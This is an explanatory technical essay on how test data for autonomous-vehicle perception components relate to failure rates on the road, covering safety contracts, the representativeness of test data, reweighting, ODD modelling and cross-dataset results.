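# Test data and failure assumptions in evaluating autonomous-vehicle perception

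## From a test score to a claim about failures on the road

An automated vehicle needs a description of its surroundings before it can choose a path and a speed. The perception component is the software that produces this description from camera, radar and lidar data. Lidar measures distances with laser light and returns a cloud of points. Developers usually build the component as a neural network and train it on examples, so engineers have no written list of rules to check. Developers judge it largely by its score on test data, which they get by running it on recordings in which people have marked the correct answers and counting the errors. Manufacturers and regulators want to know how often the component will fail in traffic. Inferring this failure rate from the score is valid only under certain assumptions about the test data and how failures are spread.

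### What the component does and how it fails

In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) divide perception into two steps. Sensors turn the scene into data, such as images and radar returns, and algorithms then interpret the data to represent the facts relevant to driving. For a pedestrian, whom they define as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, those facts include pose, extent, motion and activity. Planning software uses this representation to choose a manoeuvre, and control software carries it out.

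Object detectors are the standard example. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) examines a lidar detector that outputs a three-dimensional box for each car it recognises in a frame, which is one point cloud from the sensor. Patel and Jung score the detector by comparing these boxes with those that human annotators drew. They measure agreement by intersection over union, which is the volume two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A detection counts as correct if it matches an annotated car with a value of at least 0.5, and each annotated car can match only one detection. All other detections count as wrong, including a box in empty space, a box too far off a real car's position or size, and a second box on the same car. Such errors can make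 the vehicle brake for an object that does not exist. The opposite error is a miss, where a real car gets no box and the planning software receives no information about it.

Many of these errors have no consequence. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that a missed vehicle may be hazardous at close range and harmless far away, so they sort errors into patterns. One pattern covers misses within 20 metres of the vehicle, and another covers drives in which at least 30% of the moments contain such a miss. In their example, a vehicle is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the perception component misses or misplaces the oncoming car over several frames, the vehicle may start its turn, and the two will collide if the other car is too close to stop.

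Software that processes the detector's output can also compensate for isolated errors. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes an aviation camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while the aircraft is taxiing. The system groups the results from 12 images and confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection, in any order. Scattered misses are therefore harmless, but the same number in a row can be dangerous because they suppress the warning. For this reason Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers "detect a pedestrian in the road" too vague to serve as a safety requirement. Engineers have to add the distance, the degree of occlusion (how much of the person is hidden) and the number of consecutive errors the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

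### Training data and test data

The examples for training and testing come from recorded drives. Human labellers mark the correct answer, or label, for each input. Developers then split the labelled data into a training set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs on the training set approximate the labels. Developers set the test set aside until the network is finished.

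Developers split their data because a network can reproduce the labels of its training examples and still do badly on new ones. Data that have influenced the network, or a developer's choices about it, are therefore poor evidence of how it performs on other data. Patel and Jung's system discards detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They use three separate portions of data to set the candidate thresholds, choose among them and test the result.

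### Operating conditions and the safety case

A manufacturer's claim that a component works covers only its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as motorways by day without snow. An ODD lists what may occur, while the operating distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs when the vehicle is in use. Two fleets can share an ODD that includes rain even if one meets rain ten times as often as the other. Pai considers a careful description of these frequencies a key requirement when engineers define an ODD.

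The vocabulary for failures inside the ODD comes from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". The standard covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken and the software runs as its programmers intended. ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The triggering condition is the circumstances that lead to the mistake, while the low accuracy that makes it possible is a performance insufficiency, a limit of the technology that may go unnoticed until a triggering condition activates it.

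In the standard's model, the active insufficiency then causes one element of the system to produce a faulty output. That output, alone or with faulty outputs from other elements, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. The behaviour causes harm only if the scenario allows it, for example because another car is following closely, and nobody gains control in time.

An acceptance criterion defines the absence of unreasonable risk, for example as one accident per a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value that engineers can use to argue that the system meets the criterion, such as a given number of hours of endurance running without hazardous behaviour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses an example from an annex to the standard, in which the criterion is the number of collisions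 per distance driven that result from late or missed detections. Engineers have to break such a figure down before they can compare it with a detector's results on a test set.

A safety case brings all of this together in a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators are starting to ask for one. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the vehicle-regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted rules built around a safety case on 24 June 2026. The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object in its notice of 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do. A parallel draft global technical regulation is also built around a safety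 case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as the manufacturer's means of showing that it has identified and mitigated the hazards and sufficiently validated the system for its intended scope.

### The safety contract and two failure rates

A claim about failures needs an exact account of what a failure is. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), borrow one from software engineering, where a contract states what a piece of software must deliver as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions. For a perception component the contract reads:

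For every input i in I: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

Here I is the input space, the set of all inputs the component could receive. M is the trained component, and M(i) is its output for input i. A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions, which concern the ODD and the rest of the system, such as the quality of sensor readings. G(i, M(i)) means that the output meets the guarantees. In the pedestrian example, the guarantees include detection at a stated degree of occlusion, a position error below a stated number of pixels, and upper limits on the shares of false alarms and misses per frame. If the guarantees concern consecutive misses, a single input has to be a sequence of frames, so the choice of guarantee also determines what counts as one test.

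No realistic network fulfils this contract for every input. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, accordingly ask how probable it is that the component keeps the contract. They give each input a probability p(i), its share of the operating distribution, with all the shares adding up to 1. Written as a failure rate, their condition concerns this quantity:

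λ_true = (sum of p(i) over all inputs where A(i) holds and G(i, M(i)) does not) ÷ (sum of p(i) over all inputs where A(i) holds)

The numerator is the probability that an input satisfies the assumptions and the component breaks a guarantee on it. The denominator restricts the calculation to inputs within the assumptions, so a failure in a snowstorm does not count against a component whose ODD excludes snow. Burton and Herd state the condition in terms of success, requiring 1 − λ_true to be at least the acceptance criterion, AC.

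The probability in this formula comes from the traffic. Pai notes that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so it is either always right or always wrong on that input. Which input arrives next depends on the traffic, so the same component can have different failure rates in two cities with no change to its software.

Developers cannot calculate λ_true, because nobody knows p(i) for every input and nobody can run the component on all of them. They measure this instead:

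λ_test = (number of test inputs j where A(j) holds and G(j, M(j)) does not) ÷ (number of test inputs j where A(j) holds)

The letter j stands for the inputs in the test set, a tiny part of I. The probabilities are gone, and each test input counts as one. Burton and Herd remark that this amounts to treating all inputs as equally probable, which may not be true.

The same component can have very different failure rates in testing and in operation if the mix of scenes differs. Suppose that 5% of a vehicle's inputs in operation are night scenes, and that the component fails on 2% of night scenes and 0.1% of day scenes. Then λ_true is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.195%. With only 1% night scenes in the test set, the expected λ_test is about 0.12%. With half night scenes, it is 1.05%, more than five times the true rate. If the requirement were a failure rate below 0.15%, the component would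 most likely pass on a large test set with 1% night scenes, even though it violates the requirement on the road.

Weights cause part of the discrepancy. It also arises because developers often cannot observe directly whether an output meets the guarantee, so they check a measurable property that they believe is related to it, such as an overlap of at least 0.5 with the annotator's box. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate an "assurance gap". They expect that closing it will take both statistical confidence and qualitative arguments, for example that certain assumptions are appropriate. A confidence interval around λ_test covers only the chance variation from drawing a limited sample and does not account for a sample drawn in the wrong proportions.

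### The argument and its premises

Salay and colleagues recommend that the internal steps of a safety case be deductive, so that generalisation from test results occurs only at the bottom, where a claim rests directly on evidence. The move from λ_test to λ_true is a generalisation of exactly this kind. Set out as an argument, it starts from the observation that the component broke its requirement on a share λ_test of the test inputs, and it adds three premises:

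1. The test inputs occur in the proportions of operation.
2. The tested inputs can stand for the untested ones, given how failures are spread over the input space and how many independent tests there are.
3. The labels are right, and the test data were kept out of development.

The conclusion is that λ_true lies close to λ_test, within a margin that depends on the number of tests.

The night-scene calculation shows a violation of premise 1. Developers can correct for some violations by reweighting the score, for example if they know that night scenes make up half of the test set but only 5% of driving on the road. To do this, they need data on road conditions and must have thought to record the time of day. Patel and Jung's method selects a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the share of wrong detections. They state that the guarantee holds only for data with the same mix of distances,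 weather and locations as the data used to select the threshold. It does not automatically carry over from clear weather to rain.

Premise 2 can fail even when the test set has perfect proportions. If a component fails on every person carrying a large sheet of cardboard, and such people appear in one input out of 10,000, this weakness alone adds 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate. A test set of 5,000 independent inputs has about a 61% chance of containing no such person, in which case the score would not reflect the problem. Burton writes that the pass rate would be a suitable estimate if all inputs were equally likely to cause a failure and the sample contained a large enough portion of them. He adds that this is not the case, given what engineers know about the causes of failure in machine-learned components.

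A test set can also contain fewer independent tests than images. Frames from one continuous recording show the same street, the same light and mostly the same cars, so Patel and Jung do not regard them as independent. A test set of 5,000 frames from 20 drives may contain far less information than one with 5,000 frames each from a different drive.

The third premise concerns the measurement. If an annotator overlooked a pedestrian, a detector that misses the same person is scored as making no error, and one that finds the person is scored as raising a false alarm. In one frame from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives, Patel and Jung could not rule out that a box their rules counted as wrong contained a real but unannotated object. It also matters that the test recordings were kept separate from development, because a component that has already learned from them can score well on them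 without a comparable gain on new streets. A larger test set from the same source does not solve this problem.

Even a sound argument from these premises supports a conclusion only about the component. Salay and colleagues criticise an earlier safety-case template for not connecting such conclusions to crashes. Its sample claims include that a network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them and that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, but the template has no steps leading from the first claim to the second. Their own proposal fills the gap by multiplying three rates: how often a dangerous scenario occurs, how often the component produces a dangerous pattern of errors in that scenario, and how often a crash results. A failure rate from test data can support only the second of these, and only if the guarantees in the contract describe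 the errors that are actually dangerous.

### The claims that Burton and colleagues listed in 2019

The three premises have a precedent in the work of Burton and colleagues, who mark six places in a safety case for a machine-learned component where the reader is entitled to ask for a further argument. They call these assurance claim points (ACPs). The first covers the assumptions about the ODD and the neighbouring components, and the second covers whether the guarantees are sufficient for the safety of the whole system. The third and fourth concern the training process and the training data. The fifth (ACP5) is that the test data are sufficient to support the performance claim, and the sixth (ACP6) is that the evidence generated from those data is sufficient. Under ACP5 and ACP6 they list four narrower claims, which correspond to the premises as follows.

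| Claim in the 2019 paper | Claim point | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The test inputs are representative of the input domain | ACP5 | 1, proportions of operation |
| The test inputs can reveal faults that would violate the requirements | ACP5 | 2, tested inputs stand for untested ones |
| Results extend to the entire input domain, even where the causes of failure are unknown | ACP6 | 2, tested inputs stand for untested ones |
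| The measured value correlates with the actual performance | ACP6 | 3, labels and separation, and in part 1 |

The fit is close for the first three rows, except that "representative" has several meanings in this literature and premise 1 uses only the one about proportions. Burton and colleagues warn that a test set can match the distribution of features in the input domain and still fail to reveal rare critical cases. They also distinguish representativeness from the ability to reveal faults, since an overall score can hide a systematic weakness. For example, they found that a pedestrian detector relied too heavily on people's lower bodies. They add that the size and distribution of the dataset limit the performance that anyone can argue for across the whole domain.

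The last row is looser, because a correlation between score and performance requires a sensible choice of what to measure as well as correct labels and an untouched test set. Burton and colleagues discuss this correlation mainly as a question of whether the data come from the same environment the vehicle will drive in. None of their four claims mentions labels or the separation of test data from development. The closest they come is a warning that test data probably share the biases of the training data. Czarnecki and Salay, however, list labelling uncertainty as one of seven factors that influence performance in operation. It arises because labellers disagree about what a concept covers, cannot make out the object in the recording, or make accidental mistakes.

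## What it means for test data to be representative

The first premise requires test inputs to occur in the same proportions as in operation. Engineers often call a test set with this property "representative", but they also use the word for a test set that contains every relevant condition, or for one that is good at exposing faults. A test set can have any one of these properties without the other two.

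### Proportions, coverage and the power to expose faults

A test set is representative to the degree that it contains conditions in the same proportions as the operating distribution. If 5% of the pedestrians a vehicle meets stand in front of a low sun, about 5% of the pedestrians in a representative test set do too. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, defines representativeness similarly. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) quotes the specification's definition, under which the distribution of the data corresponds to the environment and is free of biases.

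Coverage measures how many of the relevant conditions appear in a test set at least a required number of times, whatever their proportions. If the required number is one, a set with 1,000 pedestrians at noon and one in fog covers both conditions. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) mention as a weakness of a common coverage measure that a single data point can satisfy it, even for a critical scenario.

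Sahu and Carlan want test data to include problematic inputs that expose a component's defects, an idea they borrow from software testing. They therefore expect measured performance to drop when engineers first add such data. Whether a test set exposes defects depends on the component. For example, images of people in white coats against snow expose no defects in a detector that handles them well.

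Test data can cover most of a range without being representative, as an example from aviation shows. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters between two aircraft. They divided the range of relative altitude, from 2,800 feet below to 2,800 feet above, into 100 bins, and the data covered 89.65% of them. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was spread widely over the range. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all bins of P × log(P/Q), where P is a bin's share in the target and Q its share in the data. The divergence is zero for a perfect match. They treat values of 0.50 or more as a failure, and the value for the altitude data was 1.04.

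That verdict depends on the measure and the target distribution. By Cramér's V, a second measure of mismatch, the same altitude data are good. The target was a normal distribution that Stefani and colleagues chose using expert knowledge, because operational data are slow to collect and they only wanted to demonstrate the method. They recommend that engineers look first for real-world data, then reference simulations, then a physically motivated assumption, and rely on experts or existing standards only if all of these are missing.

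Test data with high coverage can also fail to expose serious faults. Sahu and Carlan tested a network that marks the pixels of railway track in camera images. The test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels on their list, a coverage of 99.71%. The only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the coverage figure did not account for fog. Adding artificial fog to all the test images reduced the network's mean intersection over union from 57.68% to 43.87%.

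A score on fault-exposing data does not show how often faults occur in traffic. Sahu and Carlan also tested a component that recognises stop signs, which initially missed 3.33% of them. They then generated images that triggered combinations of activity inside the network that the original images had not, and the component missed 98.33% of the signs in the new images. This figure does not estimate how often the component would miss signs on the road. Deliberately misleading inputs pose the same problem, and Sahu and Carlan advise engineers who use them to check whether such inputs could occur within the ODD.

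One test set rarely has all three properties because improving one tends to worsen another. Suppose a condition makes up 0.1% of operation and engineers want 100 examples of it. A proportional test set would need about 100,000 inputs. They could instead add 100 examples to a set of 5,000, but the condition would then make up about 2% of the set, twenty times its share in traffic. If they also add the cases the component handles worst, the overall failure rate on the test set will be higher than the rate in traffic.

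### What has to match

Engineers can compare test data with operational data at two levels. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the ODD distribution from the sensor data distribution. The first covers properties that people can describe, such as weather, road features and types of road user. The second covers the pixels or lidar points that the network receives.

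Test data can contain the right proportions of rain, night and motorway and still differ from what the production vehicle's sensors record. For example, recordings from an older camera may have different colours and noise. Synthetic images can differ from real ones in the same way. Abrecht and colleagues call such differences domain mismatch and warn that developers cannot accurately estimate performance in the field from mismatched test data. They cite experiments in which a mismatch in weather alone strongly affected a depth-estimation network.

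Engineers can specify the conditions described in the operational design domain (ODD), such as weather and road type, but not every detail of an image, because the possible combinations of pixel values are practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues therefore suggest using the ODD to plan where and when to record, and leaving the finer details to chance. This is a reason to prefer real roads to a test track, where the same few walls and mannequins appear in every image. Even when the test data match operating conditions exactly in weather and road type, engineers are still assuming that the finer details match.

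A test set can match real driving in each condition separately without matching it in their combinations. Suppose that 20% of a vehicle's driving is at night and 20% is in rain, and that the test set has the same percentages but includes rain only during the day. Comparing one condition at a time would not reveal that the set contains no rainy nights. Stefani and colleagues compare the distribution of each parameter separately and use a second check for combinations, which tests only whether they are present.

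Whether test data is representative also depends on which driving it should match. ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs, distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain (TOD), the conditions a vehicle may encounter. The TOD is often broader and may, for example, include snow when the ODD excludes it. The ODD can also include conditions that a particular fleet rarely encounters, such as fog for a fleet in a desert city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare test data with the overlap of the ODD and TOD. Driving in that overlap is also what counts towards λ_true, to the extent that the component's assumptions follow the ODD.

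A test set is representative only in relation to a particular fleet at a particular time, because the proportions differ between fleets and change over time. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

### Three lighting conditions

This example shows how far reweighting can correct a score measured on the wrong mix of conditions. Suppose a detector's miss rate depends only on lighting. It misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary daylight, 1% at night and 10% when a low sun shines into the camera. In operation, 80% of pedestrians appear in ordinary daylight, 15% at night and 5% in low sun. The field miss rate is then 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, which is 0.73%. Low sun accounts for 0.5 of these 0.73 percentage points.

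| Mix of pedestrians | Ordinary daylight | Night | Low sun | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.73% |
| Mostly daylight test set | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.235% |
| Evenly balanced test set | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.7% |

The mostly daylight set understates the field miss rate by a factor of three, and the balanced set overstates it by a factor of five.

If the developers know the lighting for each test pedestrian and the operating shares, they can reweight both scores:

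estimated field miss rate = sum over conditions of (share in operation × miss rate measured in that condition)

Both test sets then give 0.73%, apart from chance variation. In the mostly daylight set, this means counting each pedestrian in low sun five times (5% divided by 1%) and each pedestrian in ordinary daylight about 0.84 times.

Reweighting also lets developers reuse the measurements elsewhere. In a city where 20% of pedestrians appear in low sun, 20% at night and 60% in ordinary daylight, the same three miss rates give a field miss rate of 2.26%.

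The correction removes the bias but leaves the estimate dependent on a few observations. If the mostly daylight set contains 10,000 pedestrians, only 100 of them appear in low sun, and the detector would be expected to miss about 10 of those. With 10 misses out of 100 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the low-sun miss rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. Even if the other two miss rates were known exactly, the field rate could lie anywhere between about 0.48% and 1.11%. The unweighted score has a narrower interval, roughly 0.15% to 0.35%, but that interval does not contain the true rate.

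Reweighting fails altogether if a condition is missing from the test data. If the data include no pedestrians in low sun, the developers have no miss rate to multiply by that condition's 5% share. If they leave the condition out and scale up the other two shares to total 100%, they get 0.24%, which is a correct estimate only for those two conditions combined.

Reweighting also fails if the condition is present in the test data but nobody recorded it. Suppose the developers noted only whether each image showed day or night. The 1% of pedestrians in low sun are then counted among the daytime cases, which have an average miss rate of 0.203%. Reweighting to 85% day and 15% night gives 0.32%. This is closer than 0.235% to the true rate of 0.73%, but it is still less than half the true rate, and nothing in the data would alert the developers to the error.

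Test data can also be unrepresentative if the test cases within a condition differ from those on the road. If all the night recordings come from well-lit streets, giving them more weight does not add any recordings from dark streets.

### An interval for representativeness

Reweighting assumes that developers know the operating shares. In the lighting example, if low sun made up 8% of operation instead of 5%, with the other conditions reduced in proportion, the field rate would be 1.02%. In practice, developers estimate these shares from limited records. The method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published in November 2025 takes account of this uncertainty when it measures how well a test set matches operation. The calculation has six steps:

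1. Choose the factors that describe a scenario and divide them into categories. The example in the paper has five factors with two values each: weather, type of road, time of day, traffic and speed. This gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
2. Count the scenarios in the test set to find the share π_k of each category k.
3. State an initial estimate y_k of each category's share in operation, from traffic surveys, weather archives or experts. Also choose a strength n₀, which is the number of observations this estimate should count for.
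4. Combine the initial estimate with records of operation. If c_k of n recorded scenarios fall into category k, the updated estimate is θ_k = (n₀y_k + c_k) ÷ (n₀ + n).
5. Calculate the total variation distance between test set and operation, D = ½ × (sum over all categories of |π_k − θ_k|). It is 0 if all shares agree and 1 if the two have no category in common.
6. Repeat the calculation for the lowest and highest plausible n₀, and report the two distances as an interval.

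The fourth step uses a standard Bayesian update. It models the unknown shares with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about shares that add up to 1. By using a range for n₀, the analyst does not have to defend a single value. A distance of 0.05 means the two distributions differ by at most 5 percentage points for any group of categories.

In the published example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues generated 1,600 scenarios and deliberately oversampled difficult ones, for instance by multiplying the weight of adverse weather by 1.4 and night by 1.25. With n₀ between 5 and 20, they obtained distances from 0.00114 to 0.00452 and called the test set highly representative.

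These distances are surprisingly small for a test set that was skewed on purpose. Using the paper's initial estimates and multipliers, the distance between the test set and the assumed operating shares is about 0.11, more than twenty times the top of the published interval. The example probably uses the test set's own counts as the records of operation, which would make the updated estimate almost a copy of the test set. The published distances for n₀ = 5, 10 and 20 support this explanation because they grow in proportion to n₀ ÷ (n₀ + 1,600), which is what the formula gives in that case. The example therefore illustrates the calculation but provides no evidence that the method can detect a skewed test set. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that test data and operating data often come from the same limited source, which can conceal biases that both share, but they leave this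 related problem to future work.

The method also assumes that the recorded scenarios are independent draws from operation, but successive scenes from one drive are not independent. The interval in the example reflects only the choice of n₀ and not the chance variation in the records, so the real uncertainty about the operating shares is wider. The analyst chooses the categories, and any factor left out in the first step does not affect the distance.

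A small distance does not guarantee an accurate score either, because the distance does not depend on where the component fails. In the lighting example, a test set that leaves out low sun and is otherwise proportional has a distance of only 0.05 from operation, but its score is 0.24%, a third of the field rate.

### Refining a model of the ODD

A different proposal is to try to build the categories around the component's failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) introduces it with the example of a system that tells cats from dogs in photographs and recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%, which both testers could have calculated by reweighting their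 results to match that ratio.

Wiesbrock calls his model a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology is a structured description of the things that can appear in the ODD, their properties, and the relations between them. Each combination of properties forms a class, such as yellowish cats with short snouts. The probabilistic extension assigns each class a probability of occurring in operation. Wiesbrock and Jürgen Grossmann outlined the idea earlier in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024).

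A realistic ODD has too many classes to enter these probabilities by hand. Engineers instead enter how often each property takes each value, such as how often it snows in Germany over a year, and then describe the dependencies between properties. These can be strict, such as the rule that it does not snow in hot weather, or loose, such as the tendency for temperatures to peak around midday, which engineers enter as a curve with an adjustable amount of noise.

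An algorithm then searches for joint probabilities that preserve the individual frequencies and follow the dependencies as closely as possible. It treats this as a transport problem, finding the most efficient way to move probability from one distribution to another. The result is a Bayesian network, a model in which each property's probabilities depend on the properties before it. Test cases drawn from the network follow these probabilities.

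Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a simplified railway. The model includes weather, signals, stations, forests and roads that cross the line. Each track has three to seven sections, and high-speed lines tend to have longer, straighter sections than urban ones. Engineers draw an abstract description from the model, such as a sequence of short curved and long straight sections, and then choose exact lengths and radii at random within each range. They can turn the result into a simulated scene.

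The model needs a rule for when to stop dividing classes, since engineers could go on to separate striped cats from spotted ones. Software testers have long used a uniformity hypothesis for this purpose, under which any two test cases from the same class are equally suited to finding a given error. In Wiesbrock's adaptation, engineers should keep dividing classes until the component's failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class.

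In the lighting example, the class "day" violates this hypothesis because it combines conditions with miss rates of 0.1% and 10%. Making low sun a separate class fixes this. Once the hypothesis holds, it doesn't matter which cases the testers picked within a class, and reweighting the classes gives the right overall miss rate if the class probabilities are right.

Engineers need to know where failure rates differ before they can define the classes, but finding this out is one purpose of testing. Finer classes also contain fewer tests each. Fifteen properties with two values each give 32,768 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 cases leaves more than two-thirds of them empty. Most of the empty combinations may be too rare to matter, but Wiesbrock's method of adjusting existing test results to match operating proportions requires data for every class that occurs with non-negligible probability.

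Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly carry out the refinement systematically with realistic resources. He argues that any approximation of the operating distribution is better than none. In earlier experiments he refers to, even rough models did significantly better than combinatorial testing, which selects combinations of properties without regard to their frequency. The day-and-night correction above, which raised the estimate from 0.235% to 0.32%, fits this argument. However, the argument does not hold in every case, because two errors in a test set's mix can cancel out, and correcting only one then makes the estimate worse. Wiesbrock has not yet examined the method in depth on a real AI system, which he names as the next step.

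### Testing for hazards instead of proportions

Many engineers object that proportional sampling wastes tests on easy cases. In the lighting example, a proportional set of 10,000 pedestrians contains 8,000 in ordinary daylight, and the detector misses about eight of them. It misses about 50 of the 500 in low sun, and developers learn much more about what to fix from the low-sun cases.

CV-HAZOP is a checklist of hazards for computer vision that Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, of the Austrian Institute of Technology, adapted from the hazard and operability study, an established method of risk analysis. They note that there are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of just 640 by 480 pixels. They therefore recommend grouping images by the challenge they contain, such as glare, and testing a representative of each group. For self-driving cars, they propose selecting "the right 100 km"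 instead of driving a million.

To build the checklist, they modelled vision as a flow of information through five places: the light sources, the medium the light passes through, the objects, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. Each place has parameters, such as the texture, position or reflectance of an object. They combined each parameter with guide words that suggest how it might deviate from what is expected. Sahu and Carlan give the example of pairing a light source's intensity with the word "more", which describes a light strong enough to overexpose objects. Nine experts worked on the analysis for a year and produced more than 900 entries. Engineers can compare a dataset with the list to see which hazards the dataset lacks.

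This method addresses a weakness of reweighting and of both probabilistic methods, which can only use conditions that somebody has thought of. An engineer who works through the light sources and the medium is likely to think of low sun and fog even if neither appears in the existing labels. But the checklist doesn't include how often each hazard occurs, so a pass rate over its entries does not estimate a failure rate on the road. Testing one representative per hazard also assumes that the component treats all images with that hazard alike, which is a strong form of the uniformity hypothesis. Zendel and colleagues describe their method as a first step, and their comparison of 100 km with a million is an aim that they do not support with road data.

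The objection partly holds even for developers who only want to know the failure rate. With 10,000 independent test pedestrians in the lighting example, the standard error of the estimated field rate is about 0.08 percentage points for the proportional set and about 0.06 for the balanced set after reweighting. The balanced set does better because its extra low-sun cases allow a more precise estimate of the largest contribution to the rate. Developers get this benefit only if they know the relevant conditions and their shares in operation. A random sample of actual driving doesn't require that knowledge, and it includes unlisted conditions at roughly their natural frequency if it is large enough. It is therefore a useful check on a test set that engineers assembled by category.

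Different claims in a safety case need different test sets. Abrecht and colleagues write that a thorough evaluation may require several test sets and slices that do not follow the operating distribution, such as a robustness set for studying a network's behavior in novel situations. They point out that risk depends on severity as well as frequency, so a rare, severe event can matter as much as a common, mild one. A developer could use a proportional or reweighted set to estimate the overall failure rate and a CV-HAZOP set to look for weaknesses. Averaging results across the two sets would make the failure rate uninterpretable.

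Sometimes the claim being tested requires data that match the proportions found in operation within a single group. Wiesbrock describes a requirement that a train's detector miss a person on the track in at most 1 in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses people with light skin in 1 in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in 1 in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly 1 in 100 million, although the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the detector must meet the requirement for each group separately. To test this, engineers fix the skin colour and sample other conditions, such as weather and type of track, in the proportions that occur for that group in operation.

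## Where test sets have differed from the road

Test data often come from the same recording campaign as the training data, with the same cars, cameras and cities. To find out how a trained network performs outside those conditions, researchers compare its score on held-out data from its own dataset with its score on a different dataset, which stands in for the road. If the original test set were representative of the new conditions, the two scores would be close.

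Most of these experiments report average precision (AP) instead of a failure rate. A detector attaches a confidence value to each box, and its users ignore boxes below a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off raises recall, the share of real objects found, but usually lowers precision, the share of boxes that are correct. AP summarises precision over all levels of recall for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. A perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. A fall in mAP does not translate directly into a failure rate, because mAP combines misses and false alarms at every cut-off, whereas a vehicle on the road uses only one.

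### Place

In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested lidar-based car detectors on KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, and on four datasets recorded mostly in the United States. Accuracy dropped sharply when they trained a detector on one country's data and tested it on the other's, and they traced most of the loss to the larger size of American cars. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2021) found that the specialised pedestrian detectors that did best on a single dataset did worse than a general-purpose detector when the test images came from other datasets. Training on larger and more varied image collections helped.

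In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained Faster R-CNN detectors separately on street images from Cityscapes, recorded mostly in German cities, and BDD100K, recorded in the United States. They used the same training procedure for both datasets and did not train either detector on images from the other dataset. The scores are mAP, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

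| Training data | Score on Cityscapes | Score on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.402 | 0.025 |
| BDD100K | 0.275 | 0.298 |

A developer who had only Cityscapes would have seen a score of 0.402 and no sign that the detector was almost useless on BDD100K. The detector trained on BDD100K transferred much better, although it still scored 0.127 lower on Cityscapes than the detector trained there. BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, so fewer of the conditions in Cityscapes were new to a detector trained on it. BDD100K also has far more training images, about 70,000 against 3,000, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

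The exact values need some caution, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe the transfer between the two datasets in one direction in their text and in the opposite direction in the headings of their results table. The table above follows the headings, since only that reading agrees with their overall finding that detectors trained on narrow datasets do worst on broad ones.

A change in road type can also affect test scores. *HiLO* (2025) presents a network that merges the object lists from a vehicle's separate sensors into one. The network's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell by 7.3 percentage points when it was trained on highway data and tested on urban data, and by 21.4 points when it was trained on urban data and tested on highway data. Conventional methods, which engineers design by hand, had mostly stable scores, except for a drop when methods designed for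 urban roads were used on highways. The network still scored higher than these methods on the unfamiliar roads.

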